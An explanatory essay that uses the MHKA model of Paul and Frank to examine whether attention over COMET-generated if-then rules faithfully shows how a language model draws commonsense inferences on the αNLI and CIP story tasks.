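# Inspecting a language model's commonsense inferences through attention over if-then knowledge rules

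## What does it mean to inspect a commonsense inference?

A commonsense inference is a conclusion that a reader draws from a text using everyday knowledge the text leaves out. *Social Commonsense Reasoning with Multi-Head Knowledge Attention* (Paul and Frank, 2020) gives an example in which Dotty was being very grumpy and afterwards felt much better. The reader has to decide whether, in between, she ate something bad or called some close friends to chat. The phone call is the obvious choice, though the text gives no reason for it.

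The missing part is a few facts about people. Talking to close friends tends to cheer people up. Bad food tends to make them sick, and someone who has just become sick does not usually feel much better. Each of these facts fits the form of an if-then rule, a short structured statement that links an event to a likely cause, effect, intention or feeling, such as "Dotty calls friends, so Dotty feels happy". These rules have exceptions, since friends can also make a bad mood worse. A reader weighs several rules together and chooses the better explanation, knowing that another sentence of the story could overturn it.

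A language model of the kind common in 2020, such as BERT or RoBERTa, reads the story once with each candidate in the gap, scores each version, and picks the candidate with the higher score. If the phone call wins, an observer learns only that it won. The score might reflect something like the friendship rule, learned from the model's training text. It might also reflect the fact that "friends" and "better" tend to occur in the same cheerful paragraphs, or that "bad" fits poorly next to "better". *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a correct final answer does not show whether a model used the relevant evidence or considered the alternatives. For example, Jev, a commercial decision system tested in the paper, returns a choice and a set of probabilities with no written reasoning. It picks the right explanation in 86.7% of a sample of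 questions like Dotty's, but nobody outside the company can say how, because its public documentation does not describe its architecture or training data.

One response is to write the knowledge down outside the model. Paul and Frank's Multi-Head Knowledge Attention (MHKA) model receives if-then rules that another language model has generated for the story, and attends over them while choosing an answer. A reader can then look up which rules received weight. It is harder to tell whether those weights show how the model made its inference.

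### Two tasks made from short stories

Dotty's question belongs to the abductive task, αNLI (abductive natural language inference), where abduction means inference to the most plausible explanation. Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, built the task from ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life. The beginning and ending of a story serve as the two observations. Crowdworkers wrote what might have happened in between. In a second round, workers changed up to five words of a good explanation to spoil it. A filtering program then kept pairs that were hard for BERT to tell apart, which cut BERT's accuracy from over 88% to just under 69%. Human accuracy is 91.4%, based on the majority vote of three workers per question, and guessing gives 50%.

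Models have since closed that gap. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, reports 87.2% for GPT-5.4. The four larger language models that Salimi and colleagues tested scored between 88% and 94% on a sample of 50 questions. High scores on αNLI are now common, but they are no better evidence of how a model reaches its answers than they were in 2020.

Paul and Frank also introduced a task called counterfactual invariance prediction (CIP). The model reads three consecutive sentences from a story, then an altered version of the second, and decides whether the third still holds. In one story, Bob has to get to work, his car battery is struggling, and he calls a neighbour for a jump start. In the altered version, the car won't start at all. Bob would still call the neighbour, so the answer is yes. In another story, Bill is at a bar, notices a pretty girl,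 and goes up to her to flirt. If the woman he notices is his mother, he wouldn't flirt with her, so the answer is no.

Paul and Frank's program derives the labels from an existing dataset, TimeTravel, so no annotator answered these questions directly. Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) made TimeTravel for a different purpose in *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*. They asked crowdworkers to write a sentence contrary to the second sentence of a story, then asked other workers to edit the last three sentences as little as possible until the story made sense again. The program compares the third sentence before and after the edit, and the label is "yes" if the worker left it unchanged and "no" otherwise. In one story, Alec buys his daughter some lettered blocks. When the altered second sentence states that he can't afford new ones, the worker has him make the blocks instead. The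 third sentence has changed, so the label would be "no".

This is an easy and mostly sensible way to get thousands of labels, but each label records one person's editing decision. A worker who changed the third sentence only for style would produce a "no" that reflects no causal judgment. Qin and colleagues required every altered sentence to conflict with at least one of the last three, so in a "yes" story the conflict should be with the fourth or fifth sentence, which the CIP model isn't given. Expert evaluators who judged 100 test items reached 84.8% accuracy on CIP, and noisy labels may account for part of the shortfall. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 91.4% human accuracy on αNLI, which pools three votes per question.

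CIP turns Qin and colleagues' material back into a choice between two alternatives. They had asked for rewritten endings instead because they suspected that such a choice makes it easier for a model to exploit quirks of the dataset.

### How attention works

Attention is a step inside a neural network that blends several items, each a list of numbers, into one, in unequal shares. Suppose the items are three rules about Dotty. The network uses the story to compute a query, which works roughly as a description of what information would help at this point. Each rule has a key and a value. The network compares the query with the key to produce a score for that rule, and the value is the content that gets passed on.

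The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, and passes this weighted average to its later parts.

A single run of this procedure is called a head. Several heads run in parallel, each with its own learned way of forming queries, keys and values, so one head might give more weight to rules about feelings and another to rules about intentions. A layer is one round of all the heads. Each layer passes its output to the next, so the second layer's query already contains some of the information that the first layer blended in.

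The attention weights on the rules must add up to 1, so some rule comes out at or near the top even when every rule on the list is useless. With several heads and layers, there is also no single weight per rule, so someone has to decide which weights to show or how to average them. A weight of 0.67 measures only a rule's share of the blend. Later computation may use that blend heavily or hardly at all, since the model also processes the story itself and may draw the inference from that.

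### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the weights pick out "Dotty calls friends, so Dotty feels happy". This looks like the reason for the model's answer, and a person would certainly give it as the reason. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the model's output. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a system with an extra component that learns from human-written explanations to produce text justifying each prediction. The component learns to write text that sounds right, but nothing ties that text to how the system made the prediction. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation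 that has little to do with the prediction, which may be worse than having no explanation.

One of their guidelines is that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. So if annotators agree that the rule with the most weight is the relevant one, their agreement is evidence only that the explanation is plausible.

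*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still uses this distinction, evaluating explanations for faithfulness and plausibility, and adds utility, meaning whether they help people do something. Sun describes agreement with human-marked passages as a common stand-in for plausibility. Faithfulness and plausibility can conflict. Among three kinds of explanation that highlight parts of the input, those built from pairs of phrases did best on most measures, but showed a trade-off between agreement with people and one standard test of faithfulness (whether deleting the highlighted text lowers the model's confidence).

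Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so it will always misdescribe the model on some input. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and type of input. For example, attention over rules could be a decent guide to a model's inferences in stories about moods but a poor one in stories about money.

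### When does a model rely on a rule?

Nobody can observe a model's "reasoning process" directly, so researchers have to measure faithfulness indirectly, usually with a counterfactual test. Under this test, a model relies on a rule if removing or changing the rule would change its output. For example, a researcher can delete the friendship rule, leave everything else unchanged, and run the model again to see whether the output changes.

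Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, apply a version of this to current language models that receive a hint along with a question. They first record the answer with the hint present. If it matches the hint, they sample four answers with the hint removed. The hint counts as influential if at most one of the four still matches it, and as non-influential if three or four do. If exactly two match, they leave the case unscored. They note that this measures whether the model's behaviour depends on the hint, not what happens inside the model. A hint that only supports an answer the model would have given anyway counts as non-influential.

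That caveat matters a lot for commonsense rules, because a pre-trained model may already know that friends cheer people up. If MHKA would choose the phone call without any rules, then deleting the friendship rule changes nothing, and by the definition the model did not rely on it, however much attention it received. Overlapping rules cause a similar problem. If one rule is that Dotty feels happy after the call and another is that her mood improves, the model can keep its answer when either one is deleted, so a test that deletes one rule at a time will find no reliance on either. This is why the definition includes changing a rule as well as removing it. A reversed rule gives the model contrary evidence, which may flip an answer that survived the deletion. Recording the model's scores as well as its final choice also helps, because a rule can shift the scores considerably without changing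 the choice.

Prediction links reliance to explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should make an observer better at predicting what the model does on similar inputs. Someone told that the friendship rule drove the answer about Dotty will expect the answer to weaken when the rule is removed or reversed, and if it doesn't, the explanation has misled them.

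### Telling reasoning from pattern-matching

"Does the model reason?" is too vague to test, but we can test whether the model's answer follows the content of the relevant rules and ignores the irrelevant ones, as it should if the model reasons over its rules. A pattern-matcher instead follows surface cues, such as a happy word in the rule that matches a happy word in the story. Both kinds of model will choose the phone call on the original Dotty question.

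There is good reason to suspect that this kind of material contains surface cues. *Story Cloze*, a related task, asks for the right ending to a ROCStories story, and *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (2017) reports that a classifier can use writing style to pick the right ending well above chance without reading the story. The system in *Incorporating Structured Commonsense Knowledge in Story Completion* (2018) deliberately uses sentiment, predicting the mood of the ending from the preceding sentences and preferring the candidate that matches. Filtering removed many of these cues from αNLI, but not all. Bhagavatula and colleagues found that BERT scores 59.5% when it sees only the two hypotheses. When it also sees the second observation, but not how the story began, it scores 66.6%, close to the 68.9% of their best model. On questions with emotional vocabulary, BERT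 scored above its average, at 72.6%, while people scored below theirs, at 86.9%.

A test case is useful when the cue points to a different answer than the content does. Bhagavatula and colleagues describe Carl, who goes to a store desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. The two hypotheses are that the cashier was rude and that the store had corn tortillas but no flour ones. A system that matches unpleasant words with each other will choose the rude cashier. To choose the correct hypothesis, the second, a system has to connect Carl's frustration with what he came for. *UNMASK* (2026) applies this idea to text classifiers as a statistical screen. It takes examples in which a cue is present but the correct label contradicts it, and checks whether the classifier predicts the cue's label more often than it does when the cue is absent.

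The same approach works on the rules themselves. The table uses invented variations on Dotty's story to show what each kind of model should do. Each variation starts from a set of rules that includes "Dotty calls friends, so Dotty feels happy", and assumes that the model's other knowledge doesn't already determine its choice.

| Change to the rules | If the answer follows content | If the answer follows sentiment words |
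|---|---|---|
| Delete the friendship rule | Support for the phone call falls | Support falls |
| Reverse it: "so Dotty feels sad" | Support falls, or the answer flips | Support falls, or the answer flips |
| Change who is happy: "so her friends feel happy" | Support falls | Little change |
| Keep the meaning, change the words: "so Dotty's bad mood lifts" | Little change | Support falls |
| Add an irrelevant cheerful rule to the other option: "Dotty eats, so the shopkeeper feels happy" | Little change | Support moves towards the bad food |

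The first two rows are the obvious experiments, but they don't distinguish the two kinds of model, because deleting or reversing a rule about feelings changes both its meaning and its emotional vocabulary. A drop in accuracy after such a change is good evidence that the model relies on the rule, but much weaker evidence that it reasons with it. The last three rows do distinguish the two kinds, because in those tests the words and the meaning don't change together.

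A model can also fail the reversal test for a good reason. If it has learned that calling friends usually cheers people up, it may ignore a rule to the contrary, much as a sensible person would. This failure would show that the model does not take its answer from the supplied rules, but not that it is matching patterns.

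## Where do the if-then rules come from, and how good are they?

COMET, a language model, generates new if-then rules for each story. It was trained on ATOMIC, a large collection of such rules written by crowdworkers. A model should ignore rules that are false or irrelevant, so it is useful to know how good the rules are before asking whether MHKA follows them.

### ATOMIC

To build *ATOMIC*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) started with 24,313 short descriptions of everyday events, taken from sources such as stories, books and lists of idioms. They replaced the people in them with variables, so a typical event reads "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment". Then they paid crowdworkers to answer, in their own words, questions about each event, such as what PersonX needed to do beforehand or how other people would feel. Up to three workers answered each question, and each could give up to four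 answers. Sap and colleagues asked people instead of mining text because writers tend to leave out what everybody knows.

Each question corresponds to one of nine relation types. In the relation names, "x" stands for PersonX and "o" for other people. Most of the examples below come from the compliment event, but the two marked with an asterisk come from "PersonX calls the police".

| Relation type | Question | Example answer |
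|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why does X do it? | to be nice |
| xNeed | What does X need to do first? | dial 911* |
| xAttr | How would people describe X? | caring |
| xReact | How does X feel afterwards? | good |
| xWant | What does X want to do next? | chat with Y |
| xEffect | What happens to X? | X starts to panic* |
| oReact | How do others feel? | flattered |
| oWant | What do others want to do next? | compliment X back |
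| oEffect | What happens to others? | Y smiles |

Sap and colleagues report that ATOMIC contains 877,108 rules, each combining an event, a relation type and an answer. These rules cover about 24,000 events, or about 36 rules for each event. Paul and Frank describe ATOMIC as a resource of 877K everyday events, but that figure counts rules. The difference matters when looking things up in ATOMIC, because a sentence from a story has to match one of the 24,000 or so event descriptions.

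Sap and colleagues showed the rules for 100 events to other crowdworkers, who judged 86.2% of the rules valid. The figure ranged from 78% for descriptions of PersonX to 95% for PersonX's feelings. "Valid" here means likely, and an event can have several likely answers that conflict. For example, someone who drinks coffee may have needed to brew it or to buy it, and ATOMIC lists both.

### COMET

The rules in MHKA are mostly generated on demand, though papers on this kind of model often speak of "retrieving" or "extracting" knowledge, as if from a store. Gabriel, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) explain in *Paragraph-level Commonsense Transformers with Recurrent Memory* that a store like ATOMIC isn't enough because there are far too many possible events to list, and people describe the same event in so many ways that a given sentence rarely appears there word for word. Paul and Frank likewise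 chose to generate rules that suit the text instead of selecting them from a fixed knowledge graph.

COMET is the generator. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, took GPT, a language model that had already learned to predict the next word of ordinary text, and trained it further on 710,000 rules from ATOMIC. The input is an event and a relation type, for example "PersonX goes to the mall" and xIntent. The output is the rest of the rule, "to buy clothes". Training minimises

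−Σ log P(xₜ | everything before xₜ),

where the sum runs over the words of the answer only. If COMET gives the next correct word a probability of 0.5, that word adds about 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only about 0.11. So training rewards COMET for making the crowdworkers' answers probable, and nothing in the formula checks whether an answer is true.

To measure quality, Bosselut and colleagues generated rules for 100 events that COMET had not seen in training, and asked five crowdworkers to judge each rule. When COMET gave one answer per relation type, choosing the most probable word at each step, the workers accepted 77.5% of its rules, fairly close to the 86.2% for rules written by people. With ten answers per relation type, acceptance fell to about 56%. Part of that drop comes from how they ran the test. Many events affect nobody else, so the correct answer for relation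 types about other people is "none", and COMET can give that answer only once in a list of ten.

At 77.5%, a set of nine rules for one event would contain about two bad ones, but the error rate varies with the type of rule. The workers accepted 92% of COMET's single answers about how PersonX feels and 90% about what PersonX intended, but only 53% about what happens to PersonX. They accepted 84% of people's own answers to that last question. COMET should therefore be more useful for a question about Dotty's mood than for one about Bob's car battery.

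COMET also tends to reuse phrases from its training data. Only about 10% of the rules it generated for new events ended in a phrase absent from that data.

These figures are only a rough guide to the rules in MHKA. Paul and Frank used a later version, COMET2.0, built on GPT-2, whereas Bosselut and colleagues measured the GPT version. The test events were also in ATOMIC's own tidy format, and the workers saw no story. They judged whether a rule was plausible in general, which is a different question from whether it helps to explain a particular story. (Paul and Frank had annotators rate that separately.)

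### From a story to a list of rules

Paul and Frank turn a story into rules in three steps:

1. A program for semantic role labelling goes through each sentence and marks who did what to whom, when and where. In "Dotty ate something bad", Dotty is the one who acts.
2. COMET2.0 receives the event and writes a rule for each relation type. One of these is that PersonX feels sick.
3. The program replaces "PersonX" with the name of whoever acted, which gives "Dotty feels sick".

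The third step makes the rules easier to connect with the story, but it also makes them look more specific than they are. COMET generated "Dotty feels sick" about an anonymous person who ate something bad, though it reads like a conclusion about Dotty.

Paul and Frank print the full output for one αNLI question. The two observations are that Jordan was playing fetch with his dog, and that the dog later splashed water all over the neighbour's porch. The two candidate explanations are that it was really rainy outside, or that the dog jumped into the pool. The pipeline produces 32 rules for these four sentences. One is a good rule: if the dog jumps into the pool, others get splashed with water. This leads almost directly to the wet porch. But the rule shares the words "splashed" and "water" with the second observation, so it would also help a model that only matches words.

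Many of the other rules are poor. ATOMIC's format needs a PersonX, so the rules for "It was really rainy outside" describe a PersonX who wanted to be dry and needed to go outside. Nobody acts in the original sentence, so there is no name to substitute and "PersonX" stays in the text. In another rule, others want to have fun because of the rain. In other rules, the dog has human feelings and motives. It feels guilty after splashing the porch and wants to clean up the mess. Eight of the 32 rules are some version of "to have fun", and because these appear for both hypotheses, they do little to distinguish one hypothesis from the other.

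### Rules written without the story

Some of these faults come from applying a format designed for people to rain and dogs. A more general weakness is that COMET expands each sentence without using the rest of the story. In an example from Gabriel and colleagues, Ella has a high water bill and walks around her property, probably to look for a leak. On its own, the sentence about her walk suggests that she wants some exercise or wants to admire the view.

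COMET takes a single event as input, which is awkward for αNLI in particular because a hypothesis there is good or bad only in relation to the two observations. COMET would generate the same rules for "The dog jumped into the pool" even if the second observation were that the dog came home with a broken leg. Paul and Frank call the generated knowledge "contextually relevant", but the only context COMET has is that one event. Only MHKA connects the rules to each other and to the story.

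Gabriel and colleagues have some evidence of how much this matters. They generated rules for single sentences from ROCStories, the same source as αNLI, either with COMET or by matching the sentence to similar events in ATOMIC. They then used a language model to score how well each rule fitted the surrounding story, and kept the best five for each sentence and relation type. Even after this filtering, crowdworkers who read the whole story found only 34% of the rules relevant. The gap between 77.5% and 34% can't be attributed entirely to context, because the 34% covers up to five rules per relation type instead of one, and the annotators were strict, generally marking ambiguous cases as irrelevant. Agreement between annotators was also only fair. Still, a rule that is plausible on its own can easily be irrelevant to its story.

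Their remedy, PARA-COMET, reads the whole story along with a marker showing which sentence to generate rules for. They trained it on the filtered rules. One version also has a memory of the rules it has generated for other sentences, which it can use when generating new ones. People preferred PARA-COMET's rules to those of the sentence-level models, but 23% of the best version's rules were still implausible, and in 44% of stories it produced rules that contradicted the story.

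### GLUCOSE: rules tied to a story

PARA-COMET still learns from rules that people wrote or COMET generated without a story. For *GLUCOSE*, Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues (2020) collected new rules from people who were given a story. They criticise ATOMIC for mixing up different situations. For "PersonX arrives the next day", it lists going on vacation and attending a reunion as possible intentions, and getting time to relax and meeting friends as possible effects. ATOMIC doesn't record which effect belongs with which intention, though a reader can guess. They also note that ATOMIC leaves out events in which nobody acts, which explains the problem with the rain.

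In GLUCOSE, a worker reads a five-sentence story with one sentence selected and explains that sentence along ten causal dimensions. Five concern what led to it: an event, an emotion or basic drive, a location, a possession, or some other attribute. The other five cover the corresponding results. For each dimension that applies, the worker writes a specific statement and a general rule. In one story, a car turns in front of Gage, who turns his bike sharply. For the emotion or drive that led to his turn, the specific statement is that Gage wants safety, which motivates him to turn his bike. The general rule is that someone who wants safety moves away from something dangerous. A reader can therefore check the rule against the story it came from, which isn't possible with a rule from COMET.

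The collection has about 670,000 entries, counting statements and rules separately, written by 371 workers for 4,881 stories. Workers had to pass a test first, and experts reviewed samples of their work. Mostafazadeh and colleagues then trained models to write such explanations for new stories, and had three of their best workers rate the results from 0 (completely incorrect) to 3 (completely correct). The best model, a version of the language model T5, averaged 2.5, compared with 2.8 for answers written by people. GPT-2 without this training scored between 0.6 and 1.2, depending on the dimension.

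These scores are impressive, but they are for clear cases. An item entered the test set only if three highly rated workers had explained it in nearly the same words. A side experiment may be more useful for MHKA: every model did worse when the story was removed from the input, leaving only the selected sentence. The original COMET, trained on ATOMIC, also did worse than untrained GPT-2, but I would not read much into that comparison, because GLUCOSE requires different knowledge from ATOMIC, in a different format.

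### The CIS² objection

Li, Martin and Callison-Burch (2022) argue in *CIS²* that the GLUCOSE task mixes up two abilities, inference and paraphrasing. Half of every explanation paraphrases the selected sentence, which the model already has. In one story, the selected sentence is "I could not find my tools", and the right explanation is that someone had stolen them the night before. The model has to work out the theft, but it can copy the part about not finding the tools. Both parts count towards an automatic score such as BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer.

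Li and colleagues tested this by training T5 on versions of the task with parts of the story missing. With the full story, it scored 70.7 BLEU on specific statements. It still scored 68.3 when they removed everything after the selected sentence, but only 41.6 when they hid the selected sentence and kept the other four. They accept that a model has little information without the sentence it is supposed to explain, so not all of the drop comes from losing text to copy. But a score that hardly changes without the later events is a poor measure of whether the model understood how the story fits together.

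In their alternative task, also called CIS², the model only has to pick the story sentence that stands in the causal relation. Picking at random from the four other sentences would be right 25% of the time. The T5 model trained to write full explanations reached 61.9%, and one trained to give sentence numbers reached 66.2%.

The 4.3-point difference is less reliable than it looks because it depends on how similarity was measured. A program, rather than a person, labelled the correct sentences by choosing whichever was most similar to the written explanation. With BLEU as the measure, the order reverses, and the model trained on full explanations gets 66.0% while the one trained on sentence numbers gets 57.2%. Li and colleagues preferred the other measure because it takes more account of context, which is reasonable, but I wouldn't rely much on the ranking.

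A more serious limitation of CIS² for commonsense rules is that some GLUCOSE explanations refer to something outside the story, so no sentence number can be correct for them. When Mostafazadeh and colleagues checked 100 explanations of direct causes, at least one worker had added content that wasn't in the story in 66% of cases. Dotty's question requires this kind of unwritten knowledge. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust BLEU scores on GLUCOSE, but CIS² can't measure how well a model supplies the missing facts.

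### What has come since

Much of the later work is meant to fix one of the problems above. *GD-COMET* lists versions of COMET that handle paragraphs, images and complex sentences, along with larger training sets written by crowdworkers or language models. *DiffuCOMET* (2024) generates rules by refining, over several steps, a representation of the links between a story and its relevant facts. It reports balancing relevance and variety better than earlier generators, which tended to repeat a few probable phrases, like "to have fun" in Jordan's story.

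*GD-COMET* (2023) raises a different problem. COMET and its successors treat common sense as universal, but what counts as breakfast, or how long a wedding lasts, depends on where one lives. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, had GPT-4o write ATOMIC-style rules about daily life in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan, and link them into chains. Native evaluators judged between 81% and 97% of the English-language rules correct, depending on the country. ATOMIC's human-written rules scored in the same range, though the two studies used different questions. Rules in the local language scored lower, at 71% to 85%. The quality of the chains varied much more by country. Although evaluators judged most of the individual English rules correct for every country, they found 96% of the English chains about Egypt coherent but only 43% of those about Japan.

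These resources can also be used to train a model instead of supplying it with a list of rules. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes COM2, a 2024 method that combines facts from commonsense knowledge graphs into multi-step questions for training language models. This may well make a model better at commonsense questions, but the knowledge is then stored in its weights, where a reader can't look up which rule applied.

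*MMCOMET* (Kim, Cabral and colleagues, 2026) starts from ATOMIC2020, an expanded ATOMIC with about 1.33 million rules that also cover physical objects and sequences of events. It keeps the rules visible and attaches images to 989,000 of them, across 19 relation types. Despite its name, MMCOMET is a fixed store, so "retrieved" has its ordinary meaning here, and the system searches for the rules most similar to the image and the question.

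Kim and colleagues also tested whether such rules help current models. Three models had to choose the right rationale for a question about an image. Text-only rules from ATOMIC2020 lowered accuracy for two models, by 2.6 and 1.0 percentage points, and raised it for the third by 0.3. Rules from MMCOMET raised accuracy for all three, by 0.3 to 1.5 points. In a smaller comparison with 100 examples per task, knowledge written by an 8-billion-parameter model gave the worst results.

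Adding more knowledge sometimes lowered accuracy, even when the knowledge came from MMCOMET. On a broader set of image questions, all four models tested did worse when given every available kind of knowledge. Kim and colleagues then added a router, which estimates whether a given kind of knowledge will help with the question and can supply none. With the router, three models did slightly better than they had with no added knowledge, and the fourth did equally well.

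## How does the model attend over the rules, and how much do they help?

MHKA has no router to keep unhelpful rules out. It receives all the rules that COMET generated for a story, including the one in which others want to have fun because of the rain, so it can select among them only through attention. In his doctoral dissertation, *Social Commonsense Reasoning with Structured Knowledge in Text*, Paul (2022) explains that this kind of design is meant to combine the readability of written rules with the strengths of a neural network.

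### From story and rules to an answer

The context encoder, an existing language model (BERT or RoBERTa), processes the story first. For αNLI, it processes the story once with each hypothesis. For CIP, it processes the original three sentences followed by the altered version in a single pass. The encoder produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every token (a word or part of a word). With RoBERTa-Large, each vector has 1,024 numbers. Every token can attend to every other, so the vector for "friends" in Dotty's story already depends on "grumpy" and "better". These vectors may contain most of the information the model needs to choose the phone call before it uses any rules.

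The knowledge encoder handles the rules. It joins all the rules for one version of the story into a single sequence of tokens. In the example of Jordan's dog, each hypothesis would come with 23 of the 32 rules, 14 of them about the two observations and nine about the hypothesis itself. The encoder then computes

h⁰ = kWₑ + Wₚ

hˡ = block(hˡ⁻¹), for l = 1 to 4.

Here k is the sequence of rule tokens, Wₑ gives each token a vector, and Wₚ adds a vector for its position. In each block, every token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, as enforced by a mask, and a small network then processes each token separately. A rule's vectors can therefore include information from earlier rules in the list, which makes the weights harder to interpret. Paul and Frank mention no pre-training for these blocks, so the blocks presumably learn to process COMET's phrases from the training questions alone.

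Story and rules meet in the reasoning cell. The story supplies the queries and the rules supply both the keys and the values:

Q = h(story) + position vectors

K = V = h(rules)

a = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of story token and rule token, and d is the number of entries in each key vector. Vectors with more entries tend to produce larger scores, and dividing by √d keeps the scores small enough for softmax to spread the weight over several items. The equation shows a single head, but the reasoning cell has four and repeats the procedure over four layers. The knowledge encoder has the same dimensions.

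The model has multiple layers because one rule is often not enough. In one of Paul and Frank's examples, Daniel wants a toy plane but has no money. Later he buys the plane and keeps working so that he can buy another. The right hypothesis is that he opened a lemonade stand. COMET's rules include ones that link the first observation to Daniel wanting money, the lemonade stand to him then making money, and the purchase to him having needed money. No single rule leads from the stand to the plane. In principle, the first layer could use the purchase to find the rule about needing money, and the second could use that result to find the rule about making money. Paul and Frank hope the layers do this, but the architecture doesn't force them to.

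Finally, a linear classifier converts the reasoning cell's output into one score per version of the story. For αNLI, the model's answer is the hypothesis with the higher score. For CIP, which has just one score, the answer is "yes" if the score is above zero. Training adjusts the model to give the right answers more probability. No training label marks which rules are relevant, so the model learns how to distribute its attention over the rules only from how that attention affects its answers.

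### Which numbers are the weights?

The letter a in the equation for the reasoning cell could easily pass for the attention weights, but it stands for the output, the blended rule vectors. A reader who wants to inspect the weights needs only the part before V:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d).

The table assigns the earlier example's scores of 2, 1 and 0 to three invented rules and shows how softmax turns them into weights. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each scaled score, then divides each result by their total, which is 11.11 here.

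| Invented rule | Scaled score | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dotty calls friends, so Dotty feels happy | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Dotty calls friends because she wanted to talk | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Dotty calls friends, so others feel tired | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

In a standard design with four heads, each head would work with a quarter of RoBERTa-Large's 1,024 numbers, so d would be 256 and √d would be 16. The scores before scaling would then be 32, 16 and 0. If they weren't divided by √d, softmax would give practically all the weight to the friendship rule.

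The example simplifies MHKA by using one weight per rule. The real model has a weight for every pair of story token and rule token, in every head and layer. With 30 story tokens and 150 rule tokens, that makes 4,500 weights per head and layer, or 72,000 in total for one hypothesis. Getting one number for the friendship rule requires adding up the weights on its tokens and then averaging over the story tokens, heads and layers.

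Under that procedure, a rule of eight tokens gets twice as much weight as a rule of four if all the tokens have the same score. Averaging also hides differences between heads. If one head gives a rule a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5.

### Can the story bypass the rules?

Most transformer layers contain a residual path, which adds a layer's input to its output. In the reasoning cell, a residual path would carry the story's own vectors past the rules to the next layer:

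new story vector = old story vector + blended rules.

Because of the residual path, a rule can receive two thirds of the attention and have almost no influence on the answer. As an invented example, suppose that each vector is a single number measuring support for the phone call. The three rules in the table contribute 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2, and their weighted blend is about 0.34. If the story's own vector is 3, the sum is 3.34. Now reverse the friendship rule, so that it contributes −0.5 with the same weight. The blend drops to −0.33, but the sum is 2.67, so the result still supports the phone call. Without the residual path, the reversal would have changed the sign of the result.

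Paul and Frank don't include a residual path in their equations, but they describe the reasoning cell as another transformer block that iteratively refines the representation of the story. Standard transformer blocks have a residual path, and it is hard to see how the cell could refine the story's vectors if each layer replaced them with a blend of rules. The path probably exists, but the paper doesn't confirm it. Anyone who wants to treat the weights as evidence should first check Paul and Frank's public code.

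Without a residual path, the story would still have some influence on the answer, because its queries determine the attention weights. But the content reaching the classifier would have to come from the rules.

### Earlier ways of attending over knowledge

Frank had already worked on two models that attend over stored facts, and in both of them each fact has its own weight.

Mihaylov and Frank (2018), in *Knowledgeable Reader*, built a model that reads 20 sentences from a children's book and fills a gap in the next sentence with one of ten words. Their program searches ConceptNet, a large store of everyday facts, for facts that share words with the text, and usually keeps 50. One example is that a bow is used for hunting animals. The model encodes each fact separately, and each word of the text attends over the facts once. It then mixes the text and the facts in fixed, equal shares:

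new vector = 0.5 × text vector + 0.5 × blended facts.

The facts raised test accuracy from 64.8% to 67.6% when the missing word was a common noun, and from 70.3% to 71.4% when it was a name.

Each fact gets one weight, so it is easy to see which facts the model attended to, but its choices can be puzzling. In one question, a character brushes aside the feathers from a bird's ___ and kisses its closed eyes. The answer is "head", and the model gave the most weight to the fact that an ear is part of a head, even though the sentence doesn't mention ears. The program had not retrieved the more useful fact that eyes are part of a head. When the model attends to a fact, it mainly passes on the fact's last term, which here is the answer itself, so this looks more like word association than an inference from ears to heads.

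The 2018 model also explicitly includes a way to bypass the facts. Its final score combines four comparisons between question and story, one of which uses only the text. In the example Mihaylov and Frank print, this comparison has the largest coefficient, 2.13, while the other three have coefficients between 1.41 and 1.84. The coefficients aren't exact shares of the decision, because the quantities they multiply can differ in size, but they do show that the text-only comparison remained an important part of the model.

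Paul and Frank (2019), in *Ranking and Selecting Multi-Hop Knowledge Paths to Better Predict Human Needs*, used chains of facts from ConceptNet to predict which need explains a character's emotion. For example, when Stewart feels joy after winning a gold medal, the need is status. A ranking program selects chains that connect words in the story with each possible need. The model summarises the sentence as one vector, compares that vector with each chain, and gives each chain one weight.

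This model applies a sigmoid function, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, and then divides each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become weights of about 0.42, 0.35 and 0.24, which are much more even than softmax weights. A weight of 0.4 on a fact in the 2019 model is therefore not equivalent to a weight of 0.4 in MHKA, regardless of how much either model relies on the facts it weights.

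MHKA replaces the single weight per fact with several attention heads and layers so that it can combine rules. Paul and Frank don't test the 2018 or 2019 model on αNLI, so there is no direct evidence of how much this change helped.

### Putting the rules and the story into one input

A simpler alternative, which Paul and Frank call joint training, has no reasoning cell. It puts the rules before the story and gives RoBERTa both as a single text. On the αNLI test set, RoBERTa-Large scores 84.48% without rules and 84.91% with joint training. MHKA scores 87.12%, 2.21 percentage points more than joint training with the same kind of knowledge.

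These figures are averages over five training runs with different random starting points. Scores varied between runs by roughly 0.5 to 0.7 points, so the 0.43-point gain from joint training could easily be due to chance. The difference between joint training and MHKA is too large to be due to chance.

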